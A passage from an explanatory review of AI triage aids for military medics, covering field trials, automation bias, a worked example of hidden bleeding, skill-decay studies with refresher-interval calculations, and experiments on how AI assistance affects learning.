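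Finding twice as many casualties is a real advantage, especially at night or over a large area, but DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, overstated the result when he said the contest had "decisively proven" the value of human-machine teams. The comparison between medics with and without robots tested only whether they found casualties, not whether they prioritized them correctly. The bleeding was staged, so the contest couldn't show how the software would handle real physiology. Jeremy Pamplin, who manages the challenge for DARPA, said that the teams had trained their models mostly in simulated conditions and still needed to test them on data from real trauma patients. RoboScout's operators also controlled the robots by hand for nearly 40% of each run.

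Triage software can shape a medic's decisions before the medic reaches a patient. Tucker (2026), in *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous, Send in…*, describes a summer rehearsal with a simulated pileup of 13 vehicles and about two dozen victims. For ten minutes before the two medics went in, robots sent back locations, pictures and pins colored red for high need, yellow for lower need and black for dead. The medics used the pins to choose their first patients. One of them, James Martin, was preparing a tourniquet for a manikin with a severed arm when blood burst from a second wound in her upper thigh. He called the remote assessment "game-changing" and said she would have died without immediate care.

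Martin may well be right, but his patients were in the open, where he could correct the software's mistakes once he reached them. The pins determine whom he reaches first. A casualty who should be red could wait several more minutes for a medic if her pin is yellow, and she could die if it is wrongly black. If both medics have already followed the map elsewhere, nobody can notice that she is pale or confused.

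Commercial products are also moving into field tests. Hepburn's *Accelerating Lifesaving Tech Through the Army's Innovation Engine* describes a prize challenge that drew 198 submissions for portable trauma sensors. The Army chose six vendors, and in May 2026 combat medics put the vendors' sensors on casualties in a mass-casualty exercise in Poland. The Army also wants devices that soldiers with no medical training can use. Those soldiers would have no triage skill to lose, but they would struggle to notice a bad reading.

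### British trials of an AI "lead medic"

DARPA's In the Moment program covers decisions with no agreed right answer. For example, two competent medics may disagree about whether to give scarce blood to one badly wounded man or to two others with better chances of survival. The program's developers try to build software that makes such choices the way a particular person would. Kitware, a software company, built some of these systems on large language models. According to Kitware's *When Resources Are Limited and Stakes Are High* (2026), the software scores each possible action against a set of human decision-making attributes, then recommends one and explains why.

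In October 2025, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and DARPA tried the idea on personnel at Merville Barracks in Colchester and RAF Brize Norton. Langford reports in the UK Defence Journal that researchers first assessed each participant's priorities, such as how much weight they gave to saving the most lives, quality of life, or a casualty's role or affiliation. They then set up AI systems to match those priorities or deliberately depart from them. Each system acted as the "lead medic" in a simulated mass-casualty event. Participants reviewed its triage decisions and said whether they would trust it enough to delegate to it. They learned only afterwards that it was an AI.

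Langford gives no results and describes the analysis as ongoing. When results appear, they will provide little evidence about automation bias, because participants believed they were judging a person. Their answers will show how much people trust someone who shares their priorities, but not whether they would have trusted the same decisions from a computer. The researchers also varied the AI's values, not its accuracy, and asked about delegation, so the trial did not measure whether participants could catch medical mistakes.

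If the systems that matched participants' priorities do earn more trust, that trust would bring risks as well as benefits. A medic may take the aid's agreement as a second opinion when it only repeats his own. The aid could also copy his biases. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment, so an aid tuned to a medic who favors his own side would recommend breaking that rule.

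### A bleeding soldier with normal vital signs

In this invented example, a mine explodes under a truck and throws the driver, a very fit 23-year-old, against his door. He has no visible wound, but his spleen has torn and is bleeding into his abdomen. Fifteen minutes later, his heart rate is 84, his blood pressure is 122 over 80, and the app shows Level I.

The casualty is bleeding, but his blood pressure is still normal because blood vessels in his skin and gut have tightened and his heart has sped up. His heart rate of 84 is about 60% above his usual resting rate of 52, but the app has no record of his usual rate, so his readings look like those of any calm, healthy adult.

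The medic has five casualties and two helicopter seats. If he gives the driver a low priority because of the Level I reading, he makes a commission error. The seat might go to a man with a shattered ankle, whose pain has pushed his heart rate to 120 and his reading to Level II. The app's error would then lead the medic to undertriage one casualty and overtriage another.

The medic might instead decide to observe the driver, leave the monitor attached and help somebody else. Twenty minutes later, the driver's heart rate is 98, his blood pressure is 114 over 88, and the app shows Level II. Nothing on the screen looks urgent, so the medic doesn't go back to examine him, which is an omission error. The gap between the two blood pressure numbers has shrunk from 42 to 26, which can be an early sign of blood loss, but a busy medic may not notice it. By the time the app shows Level III, the driver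 is confused, his blood pressure has collapsed and the helicopter has gone.

A hands-on examination could have exposed both errors. Pressing under his left ribs would probably hurt, and his belly might be tense. He might also feel pain at the tip of his left shoulder, caused by blood irritating the diaphragm. His skin may be cold and sweaty, and color may return slowly to a pressed fingertip. He may be thirsty, restless or slow to answer. The dent in the truck door is evidence too. The physical signs may not appear early, and his wrist pulse could still feel strong, so the medic needs to repeat the checks every few minutes and look for changes.

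Suppose the medic puts the chance of internal bleeding at 50%, based on the sore belly and the dented door. A Level I reading, with its likelihood ratio of 0.18, would lower this to about 15%. That is still a high risk for a casualty who might be left off the last flight. The true chance is probably higher, because the ratio comes from a general trauma population aged 18 to 90, and a very fit man early in a bleed is the kind of patient most likely to get a falsely low reading. If bleeding and uninjured soldiers of his age were equally likely to show Level I, the ratio would be 1 and the chance would stay at 50%.

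An aid that measured compensatory reserve might do better on this casualty, and so might an ultrasound scan, which Field AI Triage can use as an input. The medic would still need to examine him in either case, since there is no way to tell from a reassuring display whether it is wrong.

### Wrong advice and the evidence from cadets

The published accounts of APPRAISE, Field AI Triage, the Triage Challenge and the British trials report no experiment that deliberately gave medics or paramedics wrong advice, as the electrocardiogram and mammogram studies did with hospital clinicians. Researchers can therefore only infer from other groups how often medics would follow a wrong priority or stop looking when no alarm appears.

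Some of the most closely related evidence is reassuring. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy 12 short films each of a stranger approaching friendly troops, and the trainees decided whether to shoot. Some films carried labels like those of an AI system that recognizes objects, and the labels were sometimes wrong. Neither wrong nor correct labels made a statistically significant difference to how often the trainees chose correctly.

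This fits the finding that West Point cadets rarely switched to wrong AI advice about aircraft. But Dobos's trainees knew that the labels could be misleading, and they could usually see for themselves whether the man held a rifle or a camera. A medic can likewise see a severed leg and would probably ignore a "minimal" rating from the software. The medic would have much less evidence about the truck driver's condition, so the software's advice would matter more. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

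Dobos and colleagues instead conclude that people may ignore these systems altogether. That would also harm triage, because an aid that medics disregard can't help them catch bleeding they overlook. The Defense Health Agency says that APPRAISE's success depends on medics' trust and that its developers have designed training on its capabilities and limits. Medics need to know that Level III is strong evidence of bleeding and that Level II is almost no evidence against it, so general trust would be the wrong goal.

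### Would an aid reduce moral injury or weaken moral judgment?

Supporters expect triage aids to be most useful in a large war. In *Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems in Resource-Limited Environments to Save Lives*, Umlauf, Remley, Pamplin and colleagues (2025) expect casualty rates not seen since World War II and long delays in evacuation. Medics would repeatedly have to make hard triage decisions. Rest can relieve exhaustion, but moral injury, the lasting distress that can follow from acting against one's conscience, is harder to undo. Umlauf and colleagues think decision aids might reduce moral injury, partly by giving inexperienced medics expertise they lack. They do not claim to have shown this, and they call for research into it.

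An aid could also reduce mental load by watching over a dozen casualties while the medic works on one, and by detecting trends that a tired medic could miss. Williams's team also gives easing the mental demands of triage as a reason to automate it. But an aid adds work too. Before the exercise in Poland, vendors had to teach soldiers to install, operate and troubleshoot the sensors, and medics under fire would have to check each false alarm. Whether the load falls overall will depend on the device, and medics' opinions after a demonstration are a poor substitute for measuring the load.

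Critics worry about how triage software affects the medic's conscience. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people protect themselves from guilt by letting a machine share the responsibility, and "moral deskilling", in which ethical judgment weakens from lack of practice when software makes the hard choices. They discuss soldiers deciding whether to shoot, but the argument applies at least as strongly to the expectant category. A medic who leaves a dying man untreated to save two others has to weigh the man's chances, the supplies and when help is likely to arrive, and then live with the decision.

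Supporters and critics may be describing the same relief and judging it differently. An aid could spare a medic guilt because it helped him choose well and he has good reason to believe so. It could also spare him guilt because he can blame the software, in which case he may check its advice less carefully. To find out which is happening, researchers would have to measure both medics' distress and the quality of their decisions, including whether they reassess expectant casualties when more help arrives. If an aid lowered both distress and the number of reassessments, that would support the critics.

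Current tools leave most of this judgment to the medic. APPRAISE estimates bleeding, so it can't distinguish a casualty whom surgery would save from one who will die anyway. Both may be at Level III. In the summer rehearsal, RoboScout's pins had a color for the dead but none for the expectant. In the Moment comes closest to taking over the decision. Kitware says a human must always be able to override such a system. That is necessary, but it gives little protection if the person has stopped forming their own view.

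The moral deskilling argument is probably weakest in peacetime, when medics almost never have to place anyone in the expectant category. It is much stronger in the war that Umlauf and colleagues anticipate, where medics would make these decisions often enough to get better at them. An aid that made the decisions for them could prevent that improvement.

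## How fast casualty care skills decline and how often to refresh them

Medics' skills fade between deployments whether or not they use a triage aid, and any loss caused by the software adds to this decline. Military studies have measured the decline in triage sorting and surgical airway skills, but the figures for tourniquets and chest procedures, and nearly all the evidence on how often to practice, come from studies of civilians.

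Even well-trained medics struggle to stay in practice. Uniformed Services University's *Life-Saving Skills at Risk* (2026) describes a study in which the Army's critical care flight paramedics, who treat casualties aboard medevac helicopters, reported systemic barriers to maintaining their clinical skills. New Zealand's military medics learn emergency skills in simulation and rarely use them on real patients, according to a review by Maddocks (2020). The review found no research on skill fade in their training.

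### Triage sorting after one and two months

Before they deploy, soldiers in the United Arab Emirates learn sieve triage, which uses quick checks for heavy bleeding, airway, breathing and circulation to sort casualties into four categories. In *Assessment of Knowledge Retention in Military Personnel After Training Courses*, Ghazanfar, Fares and colleagues (2022) followed 456 people new to the method, of whom about 80% were ordinary soldiers and only about 1% were paramedics. They took a written exam of 11 scenarios at the end of the course and answered new sets of 11 questions 30 and 60 days later, with no training in between. Their average score fell from 96.8 out of 100 to 87.4 and then to 76.1.

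If every question counted equally, the average participant got 10.6 of the 11 questions right at first and 8.4 two months later. Ghazanfar and colleagues don't say whether the mistakes were undertriage or overtriage, which would matter more to casualties than how many there were.

The questions were different each time, so the last set may have been harder. A written question also includes the relevant signs, while a medic has to find them on a real person. Working medics have usually repeated their training several times and may forget more slowly than people who have just taken their first course. The paramedics in the study lost about as much as the soldiers (20 points), but there were only about five of them.

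The trainees lost these 20 points without using any software, so researchers who ran a two-month study of a triage aid without a comparison group could wrongly attribute an equally large drop to the aid.

### The surgical airway after six and twelve months

When a casualty's mouth or throat is blocked, a medic may have to cut through the front of the neck and insert a breathing tube. In *Retention of En Route Cricothyroidotomy Skills in Novice Providers*, Kraemer, Lopreiato and colleagues (2024) call airway obstruction the third most preventable cause of death on the battlefield. They taught the procedure to 89 novices in a simulated medevac helicopter, who had to finish within 40 seconds and complete at least nine of ten checklist steps. At the end of training, the median time was 27.5 seconds and the median checklist score was ten.

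The researchers then recalled separate groups after 6, 12 and 24 months. Fewer people returned than planned because of the pandemic and travel restrictions.

| Retested after | People | Median time | Median checklist score | Met the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 22 | 36.3 seconds | 8 of 10 | 32% |
| 12 months | 14 | 49.5 seconds | 8 of 10 | 14% |
| 24 months, with a refresher on the way | 10 | 38.8 seconds | 10 of 10 | 60% |

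At six months, more than half the group was still fast enough, so missed steps caused most of the failures. By twelve months, more than three-quarters were also too slow. The groups are small, and the difference between seven passes out of 22 and two out of 14 could easily be due to chance. The last group had a brief refresher several months before its test, so its result doesn't measure skill after two years without practice.

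Kraemer and colleagues recommend a refresher at least every six months, but their results suggest that is too long to wait, because two-thirds of the group had fallen below the standard by then. Ordinary work is unlikely to provide enough practice between refreshers. *Out-of-Hospital Surgical Airway Management* found that civilian paramedics had attempted a surgical airway only a few times even after years on the job.

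### Civilian figures for tourniquets and chest procedures

Stop the Bleed is a short course that teaches the public to control severe bleeding. *Can “Stop The Bleed” training courses for laypersons improve hemorrhage control knowledge*, a systematic review, includes a study that retested 46 laypeople on applying a tourniquet six months after the course. Only 30% got a perfect score. A person can lose a point and still stop the bleeding, so some of the other 70% may have applied the tourniquet well enough to work. Medics practice with tourniquets far more and should do better, but this study can't show by how much.

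For chest procedures, the nearest evidence comes from medical students. *Medical student medium-term skill retention following cardiac point-of-care ultrasound training* cites a study in which students trained on cadavers to insert a small chest drain, place a line in the femoral vessels of the groin and put a breathing tube down the throat. Their skills declined between 6 and 12 weeks after training. A medic who suspects trapped air in the chest uses a needle, which is simpler than a drain, so that skill may last longer. The students' test didn't cover the separate skill of recognizing trapped air.

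Other skills last longer. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* found that working clinicians' emergency airway and defibrillation skills decline four to six months after training, and their laparoscopic surgery skills after six to eight months. They kept their skill at inserting dialysis catheters for a year. Beginners in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* kept 60% to 76% of what they had gained, depending on whether the researchers measured speed, errors or quality.

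These results are hard to turn into one rule. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* (Oskar, Prehoda and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of emergency physicians. Many were small, most took place at a single institution, and few made skill decay their main question. In one study of 107 physicians, performance in simulated pediatric emergencies had declined six months after training, and the benefit of the training was gone after four years, which is worrying for anyone who trains every few years.

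### Knowledge and hands fade at different speeds

*Low Frequency, High Complexity* (Ablordeppey, Terian and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven emergency physicians who learned to take ultrasound images of the heart with a probe in the esophagus. After four months of monthly simulator sessions, all seven scored the full 32 points. The pandemic then stopped their practice for six months, and they averaged 19 on an unannounced test. That test gave them some practice, and a month later they scored about 26. This partial recovery is a little uncertain, because the paper reports the improvement as significant in one analysis but not in another.

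The score covers eight views of the heart. For each view, a physician gets one point for naming it, two for describing the right probe settings and one for producing the image. On the three views that guidelines recommend during cardiac arrest, the physicians lost points for names and settings but still produced the images. An earlier abstract by the same lead author, apparently on the same seven people, concluded that the training gave "durable skills retention after 6 months". Either conclusion is defensible, depending on whether naming a view counts as part of the skill.

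In newborn resuscitation, by contrast, hands-on skill declined while written knowledge held steady. McCaw, Gardner Yelton and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay*, trained 49 nursing students in the Philippines to start a baby's breathing with a bag and mask, ideally within 60 seconds of birth. Students retested after two months took an average of 84 seconds, up from 56 at the end of the course. Another group, retested after four months, took 90 seconds, up from 49. In the two-month group, the number who met the 60-second target fell from 11 of 17 to 4. Yet the students' scores on a multiple-choice exam hardly changed (16.4 out of 18 after the course, 16.6 two months later), so the written exam alone would not have revealed the decline.

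One possible explanation is that a multiple-choice exam lets people recognize the right answer, whereas the physicians had to recall names and settings unprompted. Triage is probably vulnerable in both ways, because a medic has to remember the order of the checks and do them quickly on a frightened person. A pocket card could help only with the order. The written triage scores from the Emirates therefore may not be a good guide to speed or hands-on assessment.

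### Turning a decline curve into a refresher date

To set a refresher interval, a trainer chooses the lowest acceptable score, fits a curve to the decline and finds the date when the curve falls to that score. In the ultrasound example, a minimum of 80% of the starting score would be 25.6 points out of 32.

The simplest assumption is exponential decline, in which people lose the same share of their remaining score every month:

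S(t) = S0 × e^(−kt)

Here S0 is the starting score, t is the time in months and k is the rate of loss. The physicians went from 32 to 19 in six months, so

k = ln(32 / 19) / 6 = 0.087 per month

The score reaches 80% of its start when e^(−kt) = 0.8, which gives

t = ln(1 / 0.8) / 0.087 = 2.6 months

The physicians would therefore need a refresher after about two and a half months. A stricter minimum of 90% would shorten this to 1.2 months, and a looser one of 70% would extend it to 4.1 months.

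The trouble is that the physicians' scores are known only at the start and after six months. Any number of curves pass through those two points, and each crosses 25.6 on a different date:

| Assumed shape of the decline | Time until the score falls below 80% |
|---|---|
| Fast at first, then slower (a power curve, 32 × (1 + t)^−0.27) | 1.3 months |
| Exponential, leveling off at 16 points | 1.8 months |
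| Exponential, falling toward zero | 2.6 months |
| Straight line | 3.0 months |
| No loss for three months, then a straight line | 4.5 months |

The small sample also adds uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from 27% to 54%, which under the exponential curve puts the date between 1.7 and 4.3 months. Two and a half months is only a reasonable first guess.

The triage data from the Emirates give a much firmer estimate of when scores fall below the minimum, because the researchers retested people close to that time. An exponential curve, a single straight line and lines connecting successive scores all cross 80% of the starting score at about 56 days. A unit that wanted to stay above 90% would need refresher training every month. The remaining uncertainty is whether the test's questions resemble the decisions medics make in the field.

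Other studies show that no single decline curve fits every skill. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies* (Gugelmin-Almeida, Tobase and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in which 42 pediatric residents practiced a resuscitation scenario until they mastered it, then returned after two, four or six months. The share who still met the standard was 92% at two months, 71% at four and 56% at six. An exponential curve fitted only to the six-month result would predict 82% at two months, which is too low. If a refresher is due when the share falls to 80%, that curve would schedule it at 2.3 months, while interpolating between the measured results gives about 3.1 months.

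Loss can also be fast at first and then slow down. *The Effect of “Online–Simulation–Bedside” Three-Step Teaching Method* cites a cross-sectional study of 205 medical students who had learned cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). On average, they retained 90% of the skill after one month, 74% after 18 months, 62% after 30 and 61% after 42. If they had kept losing 10% of their remaining skill each month, they would have retained only 15% after 18 months. Some researchers have concluded from this that retraining every 18 to 24 months is enough to keep people above 70%. That interval depends heavily on the choice of 70%, because with a minimum of 80%, retraining would be due sometime between the first and eighteenth months, a period with no measurements.

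Trainers can avoid most of this guesswork by testing people a few times around the date they expect skills to fall below the minimum, for example after 4, 8 and 12 weeks. The minimum also needs a better basis than a round percentage. For the newborn and surgical airway tests, it was based on time limits of 60 and 40 seconds. A medic who triages 80% of casualties correctly but puts two bleeding casualties in the lowest category should not pass, so a sensible minimum for triage would count undertriage separately.

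An interval calculated from averages is also too long for many people. When the average physician falls to 25.6 points, roughly half are already below that score. The ultrasound scores at six months had a standard deviation of 7. Under the exponential curve, a physician who scored 12 then would have needed a refresher after 1.4 months, while one who scored 26 could have waited more than six months. Gugelmin-Almeida, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *A novel retraining strategy of chest compression skills for infant CPR*, fitted the schedule to the competence of each of 118 healthcare students and report high retention. A unit with one medic sergeant and a shared manikin may find it easier to refresh everyone on a schedule that suits its weaker medics.

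### Short, frequent practice and long courses

The best direct comparison of intervals is a randomized trial of CPR practice, *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues, 2020). Nursing students at ten US schools had four short sessions spaced a day, a week, a month or three months apart, and 396 of the 475 students finished. Each session began with a test before any coaching, so the score measured what a student could do after the gap. A passing score was 75 out of 100.

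| Gap between sessions | Chest compressions, session 1 | Chest compressions, session 4 | Ventilations, session 1 | Ventilations, session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 61.7 | 90.0 | 18.4 | 88.1 |
| One week | 54.9 | 87.8 | 15.9 | 85.1 |
| One month | 54.8 | 83.2 | 18.1 | 78.2 |
| Three months | 59.6 | 80.6 | 22.8 | 68.1 |

All the students held a basic life support certificate when they started, yet on average they failed both skills and did very poorly on ventilation. By the fourth session, the group that practiced monthly was above the passing score on both, while the group that practiced every three months still failed ventilation on average.

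The daily group did best, but its last test came only one day after its previous session, and the researchers never checked how long its skill lasted. So the trial is better evidence about how to learn a skill than how to keep one, and it doesn't show that four days in a row is the best schedule for a medic.

A smaller trial in the review by Gugelmin-Almeida and colleagues followed people for a year. It divided 87 pediatric healthcare providers between traditional CPR training and short practice with live feedback at least once a month. After 12 months, 71.7% of the monthly group performed excellent CPR, compared with 19.5% of the other group. The monthly group practiced both more often and more in total, so either or both could explain the difference. In another trial in the review, which kept total hours about the same, ambulance staff took a 14-hour course either over two days or in weekly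 half-days for a month. Three months later, both groups had the same average skill score (2.5). Most of the benefit of frequent practice may therefore come from recent practice and extra repetition.

Refresher sessions can be very short. McCaw's lasted five to ten minutes, and students who had one took 70 seconds to start ventilation two months later, compared with 84 seconds two months after the original course. Video refreshers worked about as well as in-person ones, though the groups were too small to detect a modest difference. Video could be useful for medics posted far from an instructor.

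Voluntary practice is unlikely to be enough. In one trial covered by the review, 920 hospital staff could practice infant CPR whenever they liked, with a leaderboard for part of the time. They averaged about two sessions in four months, and the leaderboard made no lasting difference. In another study, staff who practiced every three months got better on the manikin, but their compressions on real patients were no deeper.

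Other evidence on whether annual courses are enough is mixed. AL-Helih, Al-Ruzzieh and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation (CPR) Competency Retention Among Registered Nurses*, retested 265 nurses in Jordan who had all passed at the end of their course. After one, three or six months, between 73% and 92% of the nurses in each group needed more training, partly because missing one item was enough to fail. *The efficacy of BLS training among fifth-year medical students* reports similar total scores at three retention tests, though students performed some steps poorly throughout, including putting on protective equipment.

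Long courses still have a purpose because they cover material that a ten-minute session can't. The *Combat Medic/Corpsman Tactical Combat Casualty Care Course Plan* (2022) sets aside about 64 hours for instruction and up to eight more for assessment. Practicing one skill for ten minutes a month takes two hours a year, so practicing 20 skills that often would take 40 hours. A unit would probably do better to save monthly practice for skills that medics rarely use, lose quickly and need immediately when someone is dying, such as the surgical airway and triage sorting.

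### What the US military requires

The Department of Defense's *Medical Readiness Training* (2018, amended February 2022) requires active-duty medics to recertify in Tactical Combat Casualty Care (TCCC) at least every three years, and anyone who deploys must have certified within the previous 12 months. It does not require regular refreshers. The services may add refresher courses, but those don't count toward certification. The U.S. Army's *Army Standards for Executing Tactical Combat Casualty Care (TCCC) Tiered Training* repeats these rules, and U.S. Navy policy sets the same two intervals.

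The Army adds stricter rules for its own medics (job code 68W). Its training circular TC 8-800 sets out annual skills validation and recertification every two years, according to NextGen Combat Medic, a website by and for medics. The U.S. Army's *MEDIC course at Fort Knox* lists 72 hours of continuing education and a skills validation as requirements for recertification. Medics who miss the two-year deadline risk losing their qualification, according to the U.S. Army Reserve. *68W Combat Medic Modernization*, from the Army's medical training center (MEDCoE), marks the December 2021 circular "update required".

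Allied rules differ. The United Arab Emirates requires personnel who take the triage course to be retested before they deploy, which allowed Ghazanfar's team to retest everyone.

The US training intervals are long compared with how quickly skills declined in the retention studies. A medic can take the last required TCCC course 12 months before leaving, spend nine months overseas and face a mass-casualty event 21 months after the course. An Army medic's annual validation would shorten that gap, but even a year is about six times as long as the eight weeks in which the Emirati trainees' triage scores fell by a fifth. At 12 months, only two of Kraemer's 14 novices could still perform a surgical airway to standard.

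These comparisons make the rules look somewhat worse than they are, because the rules only set a minimum. Most of the retention studies tested beginners, and a medic who has taken the course five times should forget less between courses. Commanders can also train their units more often than the rules require. NextGen Combat Medic's *TC 8-800 MEDIC 2021 Update* (2022) tells sergeants that they can run unit-level training if they schedule it, keep a roster and document the topics. A reader commenting on the post agrees that medics shouldn't stagnate between annual refreshers but points out that sergeants have many other duties. *Army Reserve Soldiers revalidate combat medic skills in ad hoc course* (Hernandez, 2026) reports that more than 100 Reserve and National Guard soldiers took or prepared to take a sustainment course for medics in early 2026. Regular practice between courses would be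 harder to arrange for part-time soldiers like these.

The Army may not need many more training hours. Its 72 hours over two years come to 36 a year, close to the 40 that monthly practice on 20 skills would take. Those hours have to cover other subjects too, but spreading some of them across the year would cost less than adding a new course.

A triage aid could undermine even a good refresher schedule by reducing unaided practice. Suppose a unit practices triage every two months, which on the Emirati figures keeps scores at about 79% of their starting level or better. If its medics use the aid in every second session, they practice unaided only every four months. Under the exponential curve, their unaided scores would fall to about 62% of the starting level before the next unaided session. This assumes that sessions with the aid do nothing for unaided skill, which is probably too pessimistic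 if the aid still makes medics examine the casualty and describe the wounds.

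## Learning triage before using the software

Refresher training can only restore a skill that a medic once had. A recruit who has always read priorities off a tablet may never have learned to sort casualties. One way to prevent this is to require new medics to pass a triage test unaided before they get a decision aid. The evidence for and against this approach comes from studies of students, software engineers and hospital trainees, not medics.

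### Failing to learn and losing a skill

If the experienced Polish endoscopists did get worse, they had an old habit to return to, and the emergency physicians who stopped practicing heart ultrasound seemed to recover some of their skill after a single test. A beginner who never learned triage without the software has no earlier skill to recover. The problem is also harder to spot, because the beginner may do as well as everyone else while the software is running.

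Some medical educators use the term "never-skilling" for trainees failing to develop skills because they rely on AI. Cottingham's *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (2026) describes three ways this could happen. Students may get answers from AI and never develop their own reasoning, they may not learn when to check its output, or they may stop noticing when they are unsure. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* adds "mis-skilled" trainees, who adopt the AI's errors as their own. For example, a recruit who trained with an app that rates hidden bleeding as "average" might learn that a calm casualty with normal readings can wait. Monnerat's *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* notes that direct causal evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees is still lacking.

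### Learners who did worse without the AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran the experiment closest to learning on the job. They recruited 52 software engineers who used the programming language Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, one of its add-on libraries. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half worked with a chatbot that could see their code and write complete solutions, and half worked without one. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

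The chatbot group scored 4.15 points lower. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, although four of the 26 people working without AI ran out of time on the second task. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice, since the engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. If the same holds for triage, early use of an aid would most damage the skill a medic needs to catch the aid's mistakes.

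Experience with programming in general did not protect anyone. People with seven or more years of it also scored lower with AI, because Trio was new to them too. How they used the chatbot seems to have mattered more. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the chatbot | People | Quiz score | Time on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
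| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors over and over | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

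The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, similar to the engineers without AI. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. The engineers chose their own approach, and those who asked about concepts may have been more eager to learn, so we can't conclude from these scores that asking questions is safe and copying is not. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, makes the same objection.

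Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, show how much that choice can distort a comparison. In their largest experiment, 585 adults did three easy fraction problems unaided, then 11 harder ones with or without a chatbot that already had the answers, and then three more unaided. The AI group solved 71% of the last three and the others 77%. Most of the AI group (61%) said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65%, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. But the 37 people who said they hadn't used the chatbot solved 89%, well above the group that never had one, though both had worked unaided throughout. This is probably because more determined people left the chatbot alone, so the people who asked for answers probably scored low partly because they differed from the others to begin with.

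The experiment also measured persistence by counting how often people skipped a problem. The difference was too small to rule out chance (10% with AI, 7% without). It was clearer in a reading test with 168 people, where the AI group skipped 8% of the final questions and solved 76%, while the other group skipped 1% and solved 89%. The gap in solving was larger in an earlier experiment with fractions (57% with AI, 74% without), but its exclusion rules removed more weak performers from the group without AI.

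These adults had presumably learned fractions at school, so the results are weak evidence about whether using a chatbot keeps people from learning a skill. Ten minutes with a chatbot more likely reduced their practice and made them somewhat less willing to try. Liu and colleagues tested them immediately after removing the chatbot, so nobody knows whether the effect would last a day. The participants also earned the same however many problems they solved, whereas a medic has far stronger reasons not to give up on a casualty.

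The school experiment covers a longer period of study. According to Knowledge at Wharton, nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practiced math with a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, with a version that gave hints written with teachers' input, or with only their usual materials. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% worse on a later test, which they took unaided. Students with the hint version solved 127% more practice problems. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found that the hints largely prevented the loss on the test. But the large gain in practice did not lead to a comparable gain in skill, so an instructor who watched only the aided sessions would have ranked the groups wrongly.

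### Learners who did as well or better

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI helped students learn. The 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen half could use any AI tool. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. The first test had only five questions, so the gain on it was about a third of a question per student, and it measured knowledge of facts and concepts. Triage also requires quick examinations by hand, which students can't practice by reading a chatbot's explanations.

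The best evidence in favor of early AI for a clinical skill comes from six endoscopists in Kraków, Poland. Orzeszko and colleagues reviewed the records of three who had trained with CADe and three who had trained without it, all under the same European standard, which includes at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. They compared the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each endoscopist did without AI after qualifying. The endoscopists trained with CADe found at least one adenoma in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. The CADe-trained group also found more flat sessile lesions (12.5% against 7.1%) and spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, though 38% of the records didn't include an inspection time.

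The researchers suggest that frequent alerts during training taught the first group to inspect the lining in detail. That would be the opposite of failure to learn, and the test was unaided, large and spread over real patients. The weak point is the number of endoscopists. The published confidence interval for the difference, 2.9 to 7.6 points, treats 6,000 patients as independent, but the training happened to six people. Orzeszko and colleagues themselves cite detection rates from 14% to 36% among trainees. If trainees' true rates varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two random groups of three would have a standard error of

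√(5²/3 + 5²/3) = 4.1 points

A gap of 5.3 points would then arise by chance about one time in five. The researchers also did not assign trainees to CADe at random, and they excluded later examinations done with it, so the first group may have kept using it between their unaided examinations. The study therefore gives a reason to doubt that early AI use always harms beginners, but little more. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists showed no significant change after losing CADe, but they add little evidence about beginners because they were already partly trained.

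Studies of radiology residents who use AI often don't test them afterward without it. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) asked eight residents, four in their first year and four in their third, to grade lung damage from COVID-19 on 150 chest X-rays. They graded 50 without AI, 50 with AI available on request and 50 with its scores always on screen. Their errors fell as the AI became more available, and a measure of agreement among them rose from 0.67 to 0.81. When AI was optional, they asked for it on 70% of X-rays. Each resident's unaided scores came from a different set of X-rays, and there was no unaided test after the AI-assisted ones, so the study shows that a good aid improves grading while it is on but can't show that anyone learned from it.

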